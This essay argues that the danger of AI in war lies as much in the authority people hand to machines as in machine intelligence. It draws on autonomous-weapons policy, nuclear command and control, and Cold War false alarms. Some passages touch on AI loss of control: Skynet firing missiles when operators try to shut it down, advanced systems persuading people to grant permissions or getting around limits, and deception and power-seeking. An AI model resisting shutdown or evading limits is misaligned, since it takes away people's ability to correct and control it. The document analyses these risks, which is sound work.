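# Why AI control of nuclear weapons and killer robots is treated as a separate worry from AI intelligence

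## What a system can do and what it is allowed to do

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often conflate two worries. The first is about how capable AI systems are becoming, and ultimately about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The second is about what people allow AI systems to do, especially in war, where the main questions are whether a machine may choose a person and kill them, and whether it may have any part in launching nuclear weapons. Many commentators treat the second worry as separate because a crude system that controls missiles could do more harm than a brilliant one that doesn't. Others reply that a capable enough system would not need anyone to give it weapons, or that machines should have a larger role if they make fewer mistakes than soldiers.

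The word "powerful" causes a good deal of the muddle, because a powerful AI can be a clever one or an armed one. Five narrower terms help:

- Capability: what a system is able to do when it tries, whatever its permissions.
- Reliability: how consistently it performs a task correctly, including in unfamiliar or hostile conditions.
- Autonomy: how far it acts without a person approving each step.
- Authority: the permission people give it to take or trigger an action.
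- Access: the connections through which it can affect the world, whether people granted them or the system obtained them.

Authority and access are the easiest pair to confuse. A clerk with the key to a safe has access to the money inside and no authority to spend it. A director who has lost the key is in the opposite position. Nuclear planners draw much the same line. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, a survey of how nuclear-armed countries would order a launch, call authority a legal or political concept and ability a physical and military one. Most nuclear-armed countries, they note, keep the authority to use the weapons at a much higher level than the ability to use them. (Their "ability" is closer to access than to capability.)

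### Four machines

| | Capability | Reliability | Autonomy | Authority | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Senses pressure | High at exploding, nil at telling a soldier from a child | Complete once armed | To kill whoever treads on it | Its own charge |
| Chess program | Superhuman at one game | Very high | Complete during a game | To choose moves | A chessboard |
| Ship-defence gun | Tracks and hits fast incoming objects | High against familiar threats | Complete in automatic mode, under an operator's eye | To shoot at incoming missiles and the like | A radar and a gun |
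| Skynet | Superhuman and general | A perfect record in earlier use | Complete | Command of US strategic forces | The whole defence network |

A landmine has no intelligence and simply explodes when a weight presses on its plate. Yet the people who laid it have given it as complete a power to kill as any machine can have, because nobody reviews the explosion beforehand or can stop it. Whether a system counts as reliable also depends on how its task is stated. A well-made mine, for example, rarely fails to explode when someone steps on it, but if its task is to stop enemy soldiers, it fails whenever a farmer steps on it.

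Chess programs are the opposite of landmines in this respect. They have been far stronger than any human player for many years, and they act with full autonomy during a game because no one approves their moves. This makes no one less safe, since they can act only on a chessboard. The same would be true of a stronger program, but connecting a current one to a warhead would make it very dangerous without improving its chess.

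Automatic ship-defence guns, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, find incoming missiles by radar and can fire without waiting for approval, because the crew may have only seconds. What they can do is narrow, and written policy also limits what they are allowed to do. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons allowed supervised autonomous weapons to choose and attack targets when defending crewed vehicles and bases against very fast or numerous attacks, but not to select people as targets. In 2023 the Pentagon expanded the permitted uses without requiring any gun to be redesigned. The revised directive also exempted from senior review some supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, as long as they target equipment and not personnel, Breaking Defense reported.

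Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, is given control of the country's defences before it turns against people. In the 1984 film, a soldier from the future explains that the military connected it to everything and trusted it to run those defences, and that it then judged all people to be a threat and started a nuclear war. The 1991 sequel describes the events in more detail. Bombers flown by the manufacturer's computers build up a perfect record, and the government funds Skynet and takes human decisions out of strategic defence. Skynet becomes self-aware only after that. When its operators try to switch it off, it fires missiles at Russia to provoke a counterattack.

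The film combines two separate worries, that people will give a computer control of nuclear weapons and that the computer will rebel. An obedient computer in charge of an arsenal could still mistake a sensor fault for an attack, while a hostile computer that had not been given missiles would first have to acquire them. People who fear delegation and people who fear superintelligence therefore both cite the film. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, traces the pairing of AI with nuclear weapons on screen back to *The Invisible Boy* (1957) and counts *The Terminator* among the franchises that have repeated it since.

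### Factors inside the system and outside it

In November 2025, Apollo Research, an AI safety research organisation, drew a similar distinction more formally. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) study "loss of control", which broadly means that people can no longer effectively direct an AI system or intervene in what it does. They divide the factors that contribute to this risk into intrinsic ones, which belong to the system, and extrinsic ones, which belong to the arrangements around it.

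The two intrinsic factors are a system's capabilities and its propensities. Capabilities are the behaviours it can perform under ideal conditions, with enough resources and skilled users. For example, vision software may be able to pick out a tank under camouflage netting. Propensities are the behaviours it tends to display in real use. A planning model that usually recommends escalation when the evidence is ambiguous has a dangerous propensity, even if it is equally able to recommend restraint. Reliability is the closest of the five terms above to propensity, but it is not an exact match, because a machine could do something its owners dislike with perfect consistency.

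The extrinsic factors are deployment context, affordances and permissions. Deployment context combines a use with a setting. Stix and colleagues compare an AI system that only scans and transliterates archive documents for the armed forces with one in active use for targeting. Both work in a military setting, but only the targeting system counts as high-stakes. Affordances are the resources and openings through which a system can affect the world, such as the data link that carries a firing command to a weapon. Permissions are the authorisations to use capabilities through those openings. For example, a rule may allow the software to send the firing command only after an operator confirms the target.

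Affordances correspond roughly to access and permissions to authority, and a system can have either without the other. Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that can reach and read a social media site but is not allowed to post there, and of another that is allowed to post but cannot reach the site. They describe permission as something a system's developers grant, but in war the commander who sets the rules of engagement matters at least as much as the company that wrote the software.

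Stix and colleagues concentrate on outside factors because nobody can yet build a framework based on capabilities and propensities, which they say would be ideal. Researchers do not agree on which capabilities a system would need to escape control, what smaller skills make up each one, or at what level each capability becomes dangerous. Nobody has a settled way to account for several moderate capabilities acting together. It is much easier to decide what a system is allowed to do. A defence ministry can decline to connect a model to a missile without knowing how much skill at deception would make the model dangerous.

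They therefore advise checking whether the task needs each affordance and working through everything it would let the system do. For permissions, they borrow the principle of least privilege from computer security, under which a system gets only the minimum its job requires. For the gravest uses, limiting permissions is not enough. In a footnote, they write that people should reject giving AI direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards. That judgement does not depend on how intelligent the system is.

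The separation is useful but incomplete. As Stix and colleagues acknowledge, how close a system comes to the limit of its capabilities depends partly on its affordances, so a test without tools or an internet connection can understate what the same system would do with them. They also expect commercial and strategic pressure to widen permissions over time, and think that much more advanced systems might persuade people to grant more permissions or find ways around the limits.

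### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is usually defined by whether it can choose and attack targets without further human input, not by how intelligent it is. The Pentagon issued its policy, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 revision covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A weapon still counts if an operator is watching and can override it, as long as it needs no further input to attack. Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a ban, uses nearly the same test, defining autonomous weapons as those that choose and attack targets based on sensor processing rather than human input.

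A semi-autonomous weapon, under the same directive, may attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Academic writers tend to describe these arrangements as having a human "in the loop", who must approve an action before it happens, or a human "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. US policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists this supposed requirement among the myths he sets out to dispel. The directive requires that weapons allow operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that this phrase has no agreed meaning, and that US diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right level depends on the circumstances.

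The word "can" in the definition literally refers to capability, but in practice militaries classify weapons largely by what they are authorised to do. Just Security's best example is the Altius, a family of drones from the US company Anduril. The drones can recognise and track targets and carry out an entire mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call before an Altius attacks. That rule makes the Altius semi-autonomous despite its capabilities, and a change of orders would move it into the autonomous class.

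A photograph of a drone does not show outsiders what orders it was given. In 2021 a United Nations report described the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the weapon had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes. Inspecting the drone would not settle the dispute, which is about what its users let it do.

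The capacity to attack without a human operator also does not depend on recent advances. Just Security points to the Israeli Harpy, which from the early 1990s could detect and destroy radar transmitters and was arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's technical definition. Modern software lets weapons recognise more things and makes older categories harder to apply. If an operator sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks and the formation scatters before the swarm arrives, Just Security finds it unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one or whether the operator's choice of target no longer covers them. In June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

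### Who may order a nuclear launch, and how fast

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications that leaders rely on to order the use of nuclear weapons or hold them back. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that US doctrine separates the exercise of authority from the equipment that carries it. Shanahan lists five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces after a decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the equipment includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

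In the United States, only the president has launch authority, the right to order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers must still judge whether an order is legal, though doubts are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* finds that a single head of state holds launch authority in practically every nuclear-armed country. Lewis and Tertrais agree that France and Russia resemble the American model, but say that in Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel the decision is expected to be collective, even where the prime minister could legally act alone.

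A leader who orders a nuclear launch depends on many other people to check the order and carry it out. Nearly all nuclear-armed states say they require two people to act together at certain points. This two-person rule divides the ability to launch, so that no single officer can use a weapon that the leader has not ordered. According to Lewis and Tertrais, even Perimetr, a Russian system sometimes described as an automatic doomsday machine, has to be switched on and keeps a person in the decision. They discuss such arrangements as part of what the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma. The weapons should always fire on a legitimate order and never without one, but measures that help meet one requirement tend to make the other harder to meet.

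Warning of a missile attack reaches the president through a chain that starts with satellites. In a timeline of a hypothetical Russian attack published by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, an American infrared satellite detects a missile's hot plume about one minute after launch, and ground radars detect the missiles later. The warning system checks for agreement between two independent sources that rely on different physics, typically infrared and radar, because a fault that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other at the same moment. The military calls this practice dual phenomenology.

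A 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which oversees the country's nuclear forces, divides missile warning into three tasks. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes them from the released text. Detection means telling a launch apart from background noise such as solar glare or the aurora. Discrimination means working out whether the launch threatens anyone the system protects, and notification means sending the result to command centres. Staff can adjust how readily the system reports, but according to the instruction, they can never eliminate false reports. Under the instruction, commanders accept more false alarms in exchange for faster warning of short-range missiles in a regional war, but have little room for error in warning of an attack on the American homeland.

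If the warning looks real, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary and senior officers, who present their assessment and the options. Prepared war plans travel with the president in a case known as the football. To give an order, the president proves his identity with codes from a card he carries, and Strategic Command then carries out the plan he has chosen.

Missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. To launch before the warheads land, the United States would have to detect and assess the attack, hold the conference and transmit orders within that time. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts therefore estimate the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information and choose. Singer gives a traditional window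 of roughly 15 to 30 minutes for both verifying the attack and weighing a response, and warns that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut it to under 10. These figures are for the worst case. Submarines would probably survive a first strike and bombers can leave their bases early, so a president could choose to wait, and in a slower crisis leaders might have days or weeks.

The difference between formal and real authority begins to matter in this short window. Formal authority is the right to decide, which the president keeps even when sensors and computers supply the information. Real authority is actual influence over what someone decides. A person with only a few minutes to read a screen and choose from a list of prepared options relies heavily on the people or machines that produced them. Shanahan worries that AI in neighbouring intelligence systems could shape a leader's view of events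 without the leader knowing it, and that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it, grows stronger under stress. National pledges to keep people in control of nuclear launch mostly protect formal authority.

### Two sets of rules

Existing arms-control and military rules already treat the two worries separately. Directive 3000.09, the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the declarations on nuclear launch all concern what a machine may decide. They apply to simple machines as well as sophisticated ones, because coverage depends on a weapon's role in choosing to attack.

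Rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, start instead with what a system can do. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers based on the computing power they use to train a model. Before releasing a frontier model, they must publish a report on its capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier draft used a separate term, "dangerous capabilities", which legislators merged into "catastrophic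 risk", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) covers AI models that help someone make or release a nuclear weapon, whereas military policy is concerned with machines that take part in the order to fire one. The law also touches on authority, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder if a human did it. The definition, however, excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A developer that sells a model to the Pentagon must still report on the model, but need not count the Pentagon's lawful use of it as a catastrophic risk.

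The European Union draws a similar distinction. Its code of practice for general-purpose models, which helps developers comply with the EU AI Act, lists loss of control among the systemic risks they must assess. The code defines this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues found that the code accompanies this definition with a list of capabilities and behaviours such as deception, self-replication and power-seeking. The Act itself exempts AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers a targeting system built only for an army, whatever its capabilities, but a system sold to both armies and civilian firms remains under the Act for its civilian uses.

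Company safety frameworks also set thresholds based on what a model can do. By late 2025 one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company, and Google DeepMind had set one at a substantial acceleration of AI development. Stix and colleagues cite both to show how much such measures differ. Neither threshold depends on who the customer is. Usage policies and contracts govern what an army may do with a model, and in February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly disputed such terms, including those on the use of Anthropic's Claude model in fully autonomous weapons.

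Some military uses of AI fit neither set of rules well. Scale AI, an American company, promotes what it calls agentic warfare, in which AI agents gather incoming data, draft courses of action for commanders and carry out some of the steps. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such a system would fall under the Pentagon's definitions, which cover weapons but not the planning that comes before their use. If the system runs on a frontier model, the developer will have tested the model's capabilities before release, but neither SB 53 nor the EU Act limits which decisions a general may hand over to it.

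## The view that the danger lies in the authority people hand over

The argument that people give machines too much authority is older than modern AI. In 1960 the best game-playing computers could beat their programmers at checkers and played chess like a fair amateur. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), warned that such machines could already be dangerous. He worried most about speed, because a machine no cleverer than its operators can still act so fast that it may finish before they understand what it is doing.

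Wiener did not think an off switch solved this, because operators also need to know in time that they should use it. He compared operators who lack this knowledge to patients with a nerve disease who have healthy muscles but cannot feel the position of their legs, so they fall over. In another example, a factory follows a program to make as many bottles as possible, and unsold stock bankrupts the owner before he learns that production should have stopped six months earlier.

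Norbert Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to push the button in a nuclear war, and he suspected that simpler automatic devices already had some part in it. A machine could not learn this from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably kill everyone, so its designers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while destroying the country.

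Wiener also gave a reason to worry about intelligence itself. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He expected the danger of machines dominating people to grow as the machines improved, so he cannot have thought that authority was the whole problem.

In 2015, in Edge's *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that fear of superintelligence distracts people from a nearer danger, which is that they will hand control of their affairs to machines that cannot think, giving them "authority far beyond their competence". Each step looks sensible, because a calculator is faster than working on paper and almost never wrong, and satellite navigation is better than most drivers at knowing where they are. But people tend to credit useful machines with more understanding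 than they have, and then ask them to do things they were never built for.

He objected to machines having more authority than their competence justified, not to their having authority at all. He wrote that if a diagnostic program turned out to be better than human experts, doctors would have a moral duty to use it, and a doctor who defied it could expect a malpractice suit. The mismatch between authority and competence can therefore disappear if machines become more competent.

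The philosopher Alva Noë wrote in NHPR's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?* (2017) that AI's big problem is autonomy rather than intelligence. By autonomy he meant having interests of one's own, as even a primitive organism seems to, and he thought that the smartest computers have none. In the military sense, autonomy means acting without human approval, so a landmine is completely autonomous even though it has no interests. Following an interview Dennett had given, Noë worried that people would lose skills by relying on machines. Car mechanics already depend on diagnostic computers, and drivers may forget how to drive. His point matters for weapons because people who have lost a skill may be unable to take a job back from a machine, even if they still have the right to.

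In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a two-step path from increasing AI capabilities to disaster. More capable systems first gain more power, and people then lose control of them. The paper defines power as the ability to modify one's environment, which is close to authority and access combined. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They say that those who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about preventing the first step, and so concentrate on making sure that powerful systems will not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining catastrophic power at all.

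Their methods mostly come from ordinary engineering. A system should have only the access its task requires, it should stop automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, and people should be able to reverse what it does. They have less confidence in requiring a person to approve every action, because they expect that either the person will start approving actions without checking them or a less careful rival will win. In September 2025, they added in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

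### The argument in four premises

Together these writers supply the parts of one argument, though none of them sets it out in quite this form:

1. A system's errors do harm only through what the system can reach.
2. Weapons, and nuclear weapons above all, can make a single error irreversible.
3. Simple machines already make errors that would be catastrophic if weapons acted on them.
4. People choose how much authority to give machines, and they can withhold it today.

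If all four are true, governments can remove much of the danger now, without settling how intelligent AI will become. They also cannot assume the danger will go away as AI improves.

The first premise holds only if "reach" includes the people who read a machine's output, because a warning computer that isn't connected to any missile can still send bomber crews running to their aircraft. The main reply from people who worry about capability is that a sufficiently capable system might also obtain connections that nobody meant to give it.

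The second premise is that some mistakes cannot be reversed. When American bomber crews started their engines because of a false alarm in June 1980, they could shut them down again, but nobody can call back a ballistic missile. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to make actions reversible works for most software, but with a missile, people can apply it only before the launch.

### False alarms from 1979 to 1983

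The best evidence for the third premise comes from the Cold War, when computers that nobody would call intelligent reported nuclear attacks that were not happening. After a run of such alarms, US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American warning system. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) found that in 18 months command posts had held 3,703 routine conferences to deal with sensor readings and equipment changes, and another 147, or about two a week, to judge detections that might have threatened North America. Only four of these events led to a threat assessment conference, the next level, which brings in more senior officers. None reached the third level, which would have included the president.

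One of the four took place on 9 November 1979. Screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that runs missile warning, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to documents from the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that, unlike earlier false warnings, this one showed what an actual Soviet first strike might have looked like, with an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

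The cause was software that simulated a Soviet attack. NORAD was using it to test its computers, and it somehow got into the live warning display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to President Carter that there should be no errors in such matters.

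Robert Gates, later the US defence secretary, told a story in his memoirs that the same account dates to November 1979. A military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when the aide rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates heard the story second-hand, and his numbers do not match the 1,400 missiles on the screens, so the details are uncertain.

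A faulty 46-cent chip caused the alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. At 2:26 in the morning, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. NORAD's own staff saw nothing wrong because they had no display of what their computers were sending out.

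Officers at the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons: the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of any plausible attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Engineers then changed the program to catch a repeat of the fault. The fault recurred on 6 June, and crews went to their bombers again. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter that the change had not immediately identified the fault.

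Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had recognized the machines' errors. Brown likewise told Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable action. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured and argued, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that officers might have been jumpier if a real Soviet missile test had coincided with the alarm or if relations with Moscow had been worse. Hart and Goldwater also wondered whether officers, who seemed confused even after dismissing the data, could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of false readings.

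On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when a satellite system reported that the United States had fired missiles, eventually five. According to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, his orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, and tensions were high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks before, killing 269 people. Petrov reported a false alarm instead. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* traces the error to sunlight glinting off clouds.

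Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. The first reason would not have helped the Americans in November 1979, when the false attack was as large as a real one. The radar evidence was also weak at first, because radar would have detected real missiles only some minutes later. Petrov was partly following a hunch. He also had no power to launch anything, so nobody can know what his superiors would have done with a different report.

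These cases firmly establish that simple machines make catastrophic mistakes, but they are weaker evidence that people reliably catch them. Anyone who studies the record lives in a world where no false alarm led to nuclear war, so they would find a clean record whether the officers were very good or just lucky. Some of the officers' work was also simple enough to automate. A program could have compared NORAD's messages with the raw sensor data, and after June 1980 engineers added checks that traced each message through the system.

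### An invented warning system

An invented example shows how much difference authority can make, and where capability matters more. Suppose a warning system judges one ambiguous event a day, such as an unusual heat source, and each event has a 1 in 10 million chance of being a real attack. The system raises the alarm for 99.9% of real attacks and 0.1% of other events.

This sounds like an excellent machine, but nearly all of its alarms are false. In 10 billion events there would be about 1,000 real attacks, of which the system would detect 999. It would also raise about 10 million false alarms. An alarm is therefore real about once in 10,000 times:

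(0.0000001 × 0.999) ÷ (0.0000001 × 0.999 + 0.9999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0001

If the system launches missiles automatically at every alarm, it starts a nuclear war by mistake about every 1,000 days. Suppose an officer must approve each launch and stops 99% of those triggered by false alarms. The table compares this with improved machines that launch without an officer's approval. These machines raise fewer false alarms and still detect real attacks at the same rate.

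| Arrangement | Average time between false launches | Chance of at least one in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Original machine, automatic launch | 2.7 years | Almost certain |
| Machine 10 times better, automatic launch | 27 years | 84% |
| Original machine with an officer | About 270 years | 17% |
| Machine 1,000 times better, automatic launch | About 2,700 years | 2% |
| Machine 1,000 times better with an officer | About 270,000 years | 0.02% |

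Relying on the officer helps as much as a hundredfold improvement in the machine, so taking away the machine's authority to launch helps much more than a tenfold improvement but less than a thousandfold one. The fourth row is evidence against the view that only authority matters. Even after a thousandfold improvement, though, only about 1 in 11 of the machine's alarms would be real.

The result depends on several assumptions, and the most doubtful is that the officer's mistakes are independent of the machine's. An officer who sees only the machine's display will tend to be wrong when the machine is wrong, and one who has watched it perform well for years may stop questioning it. The last row depends most on this assumption, because an officer gets very little practice at catching errors when the machine almost never makes them. The example also treats every day alike, although a single broken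 chip can cause several alarms in a week. And it assumes fewer false alarms than real warning systems produced around 1980, when false attacks reached command posts on 9 November 1979 and on 3 and 6 June 1980.

An officer can also wrongly stop a response to a real attack. Suppose he does so in one real attack out of ten. In the example, a real attack comes about once in 27,000 years, so he would block a justified launch about once in 270,000 years. He would stop roughly 100,000 false launches for every justified one he blocked. Blocking a justified launch may also do less harm than it seems, because submarines could still retaliate.

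These odds would be very different in a crisis. If the chance that an event is real rose to 1 in 1,000, half of all alarms would be genuine, and the same officer would stop only about 10 false launches for every real one he blocked. Relying on officers might also make a real attack more likely, because an enemy who knew that they often hesitate could be more tempted to strike. People who favour a fast response rely on this argument more than on any claim about the accuracy of computers.

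### Whether people can withhold the authority

Two orders issued just after the June 1980 alarms give the fourth premise some support, because neither required a better computer. Until then, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command was instructed to alert bomber and tanker crews at any indication of attack. Hart and Goldwater report that his new instructions were to compare NORAD's warning with data straight from the sensors first, under most conditions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff went further that month. According to a declassified military history in the National Security Archive, they ordered commanders not to move forces in response to computer-generated threat data without confirmation.

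Commanders had less reason to give up speed in the launch itself. Under a policy of launch on warning, a country fires its missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the enemy warheads land. National Security Archive (2019) describes an American policy that avoided relying irrevocably on this option but left Soviet planners very unsure what the United States would do. Richard Garwin, a science adviser, thought the option strengthened deterrence. Fred Iklé, who later served in the Reagan administration, condemned it in the *Washington Post*. The computer scientist Alan Borning (1987) asked whether any country could responsibly adopt such a policy given how its warning computers had behaved.

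Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued the defence secretary with support from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, arguing that launch on warning took away Congress's power to declare war. A district judge dismissed the case in 1984 as a political matter. At the appeal hearing in July 1985 (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, *Johnson vs. Weinberger*, 1985), his lawyer asked the court to declare launch-on-warning capability unconstitutional. The appeal judges also rejected the case, the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reported, because there was no evidence that the government had officially adopted the policy and federal courts cannot give advisory opinions.

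Johnson's suit failed because being able to launch on warning is not the same as having decided to do so. The government had good strategic reasons to keep that decision unclear, since uncertainty was part of the deterrent. Authority over nuclear weapons may well be a human choice, but a few officials make that choice in secret, and outsiders have trouble finding out what they chose.

Rivalry can also push officials to delegate more. In the 1980s Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could respond, so they built Perimetr, a system that could send launch orders with only a few people in a bunker taking part. People were still involved in the decision, but far fewer of them could prevent a mistake.

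Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, and their optimism is hard to extend to it. In civilian industry, they expect market forces and regulators to punish careless firms, and they cite Cruise and Uber, which had poor safety records in self-driving cars and fell behind. An army with a flawed warning system may get no such correction until the flaw causes harm. Military AI also seems closer to nuclear weapons than to nuclear power. Narayanan and Kapoor note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not power stations, because accidents at a power station mainly hurt the country that built it.

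### If machines are no longer clueless

Dennett was writing about machines that were clueless about nearly everything, and frontier models no longer fit that description. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They also became good at forecasting world events, which is closer to the work of a warning officer. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting may still hold, but AI systems already forecast better than the typical member of the public.

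A defender of Dennett could reply that he was talking about understanding, which a machine might lack however well it performs. But Dennett also held that competence does not require comprehension, and he would have let a program without understanding overrule a doctor if it made better diagnoses. By that standard, a nuclear warning system that was competent enough would also deserve more authority.

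The remaining part of his argument is about proof. A hospital can compare thousands of diagnoses with what later happened to the patients, forecasters can check their predictions on hundreds of questions with known answers, and mathematicians can check a proof line by line. Nobody has a comparable record of nuclear attacks. To be 95% confident that the thousandfold machine in the example has a false-alarm rate of one in a million, its builders would need about 3 million harmless events in a row without an alarm. At one event a day, that would take more than 8,000 years.

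Simulations could supply the events much faster, but they contain only the problems that somebody thought to simulate. Nobody had anticipated the chip that turned zeros into twos, and the November 1979 alarm came from the simulation software itself. An enemy might also try to deceive the system in ways its designers never considered. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations will require a system to succeed at less important tasks before they trust it with consequential ones. That approach is sensible for a delivery robot, but success at lesser tasks may show little about how a nuclear launch system would perform in its first real crisis.

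The officer's 99% has the same weakness, since nobody has tested officers on hundreds of convincing false attacks either. Without proof that people are reliable, the case for keeping the decision with a person rests on two other points: delay does little harm when most alarms are false and submarines can still retaliate, and an officer can look for evidence from outside the machine.

Better models could still be useful in the warning centre. A 2026 model shown the screens of June 1980 would probably have noticed within seconds that the twos were appearing at random and that no sensor had detected a launch. It could have told the officers this without having any power to move bombers, although advice that good would, over time, gain considerable authority in practice.

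The argument from proof is also much weaker for weapons that armed forces use often. The crew of a ship-defence gun can fire it at hundreds of practice targets and count the mistakes. If such a gun made fewer errors than the sailors it replaced, Dennett's reasoning about doctors would seem to apply to it.

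## Whether a better machine should be trusted to kill

Dennett's reasoning about doctors assumes that a machine should be given authority if it makes fewer mistakes. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum denied this in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He had written ELIZA, an early chatbot, in the 1960s and was troubled that its users thought the computer was intelligent. But his objection to giving computers certain jobs did not depend on their lacking intelligence. In a passage that Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024) quotes at length, he wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements but "ought not be given such tasks", because even if they might reach correct decisions, they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

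In the same passage, Weizenbaum made a weaker argument, that people should not yet give computers tasks that demand wisdom because nobody knew how to make computers wise. Building a wise computer would answer that argument, but not his objection to the basis of a computer's decisions. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he also distinguished deciding, which a programmer can reduce to calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement and draws on emotion as well as fact. On this view, a computer could decide whether a man matches the description of an enemy fighter, but only a person could choose to kill him.

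Later writers on autonomous weapons have given more specific reasons for leaving that choice to people. Some appeal to the dignity of the person killed, and others to the need for someone to be held responsible for the death.

### Dignity

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, set out the dignity argument. He asked whether it would still be wrong to let robots decide whom to kill if they could obey the laws of war and would save lives on average. If it would, he wrote, nothing else could justify using them, "no matter the level of technical competence at which they operate". He believed that a human being somewhere must decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. Handing the decision to a machine also removes the moment in which a person might hold back. The argument covers enemy fighters, whom soldiers may lawfully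 kill, as well as civilians.

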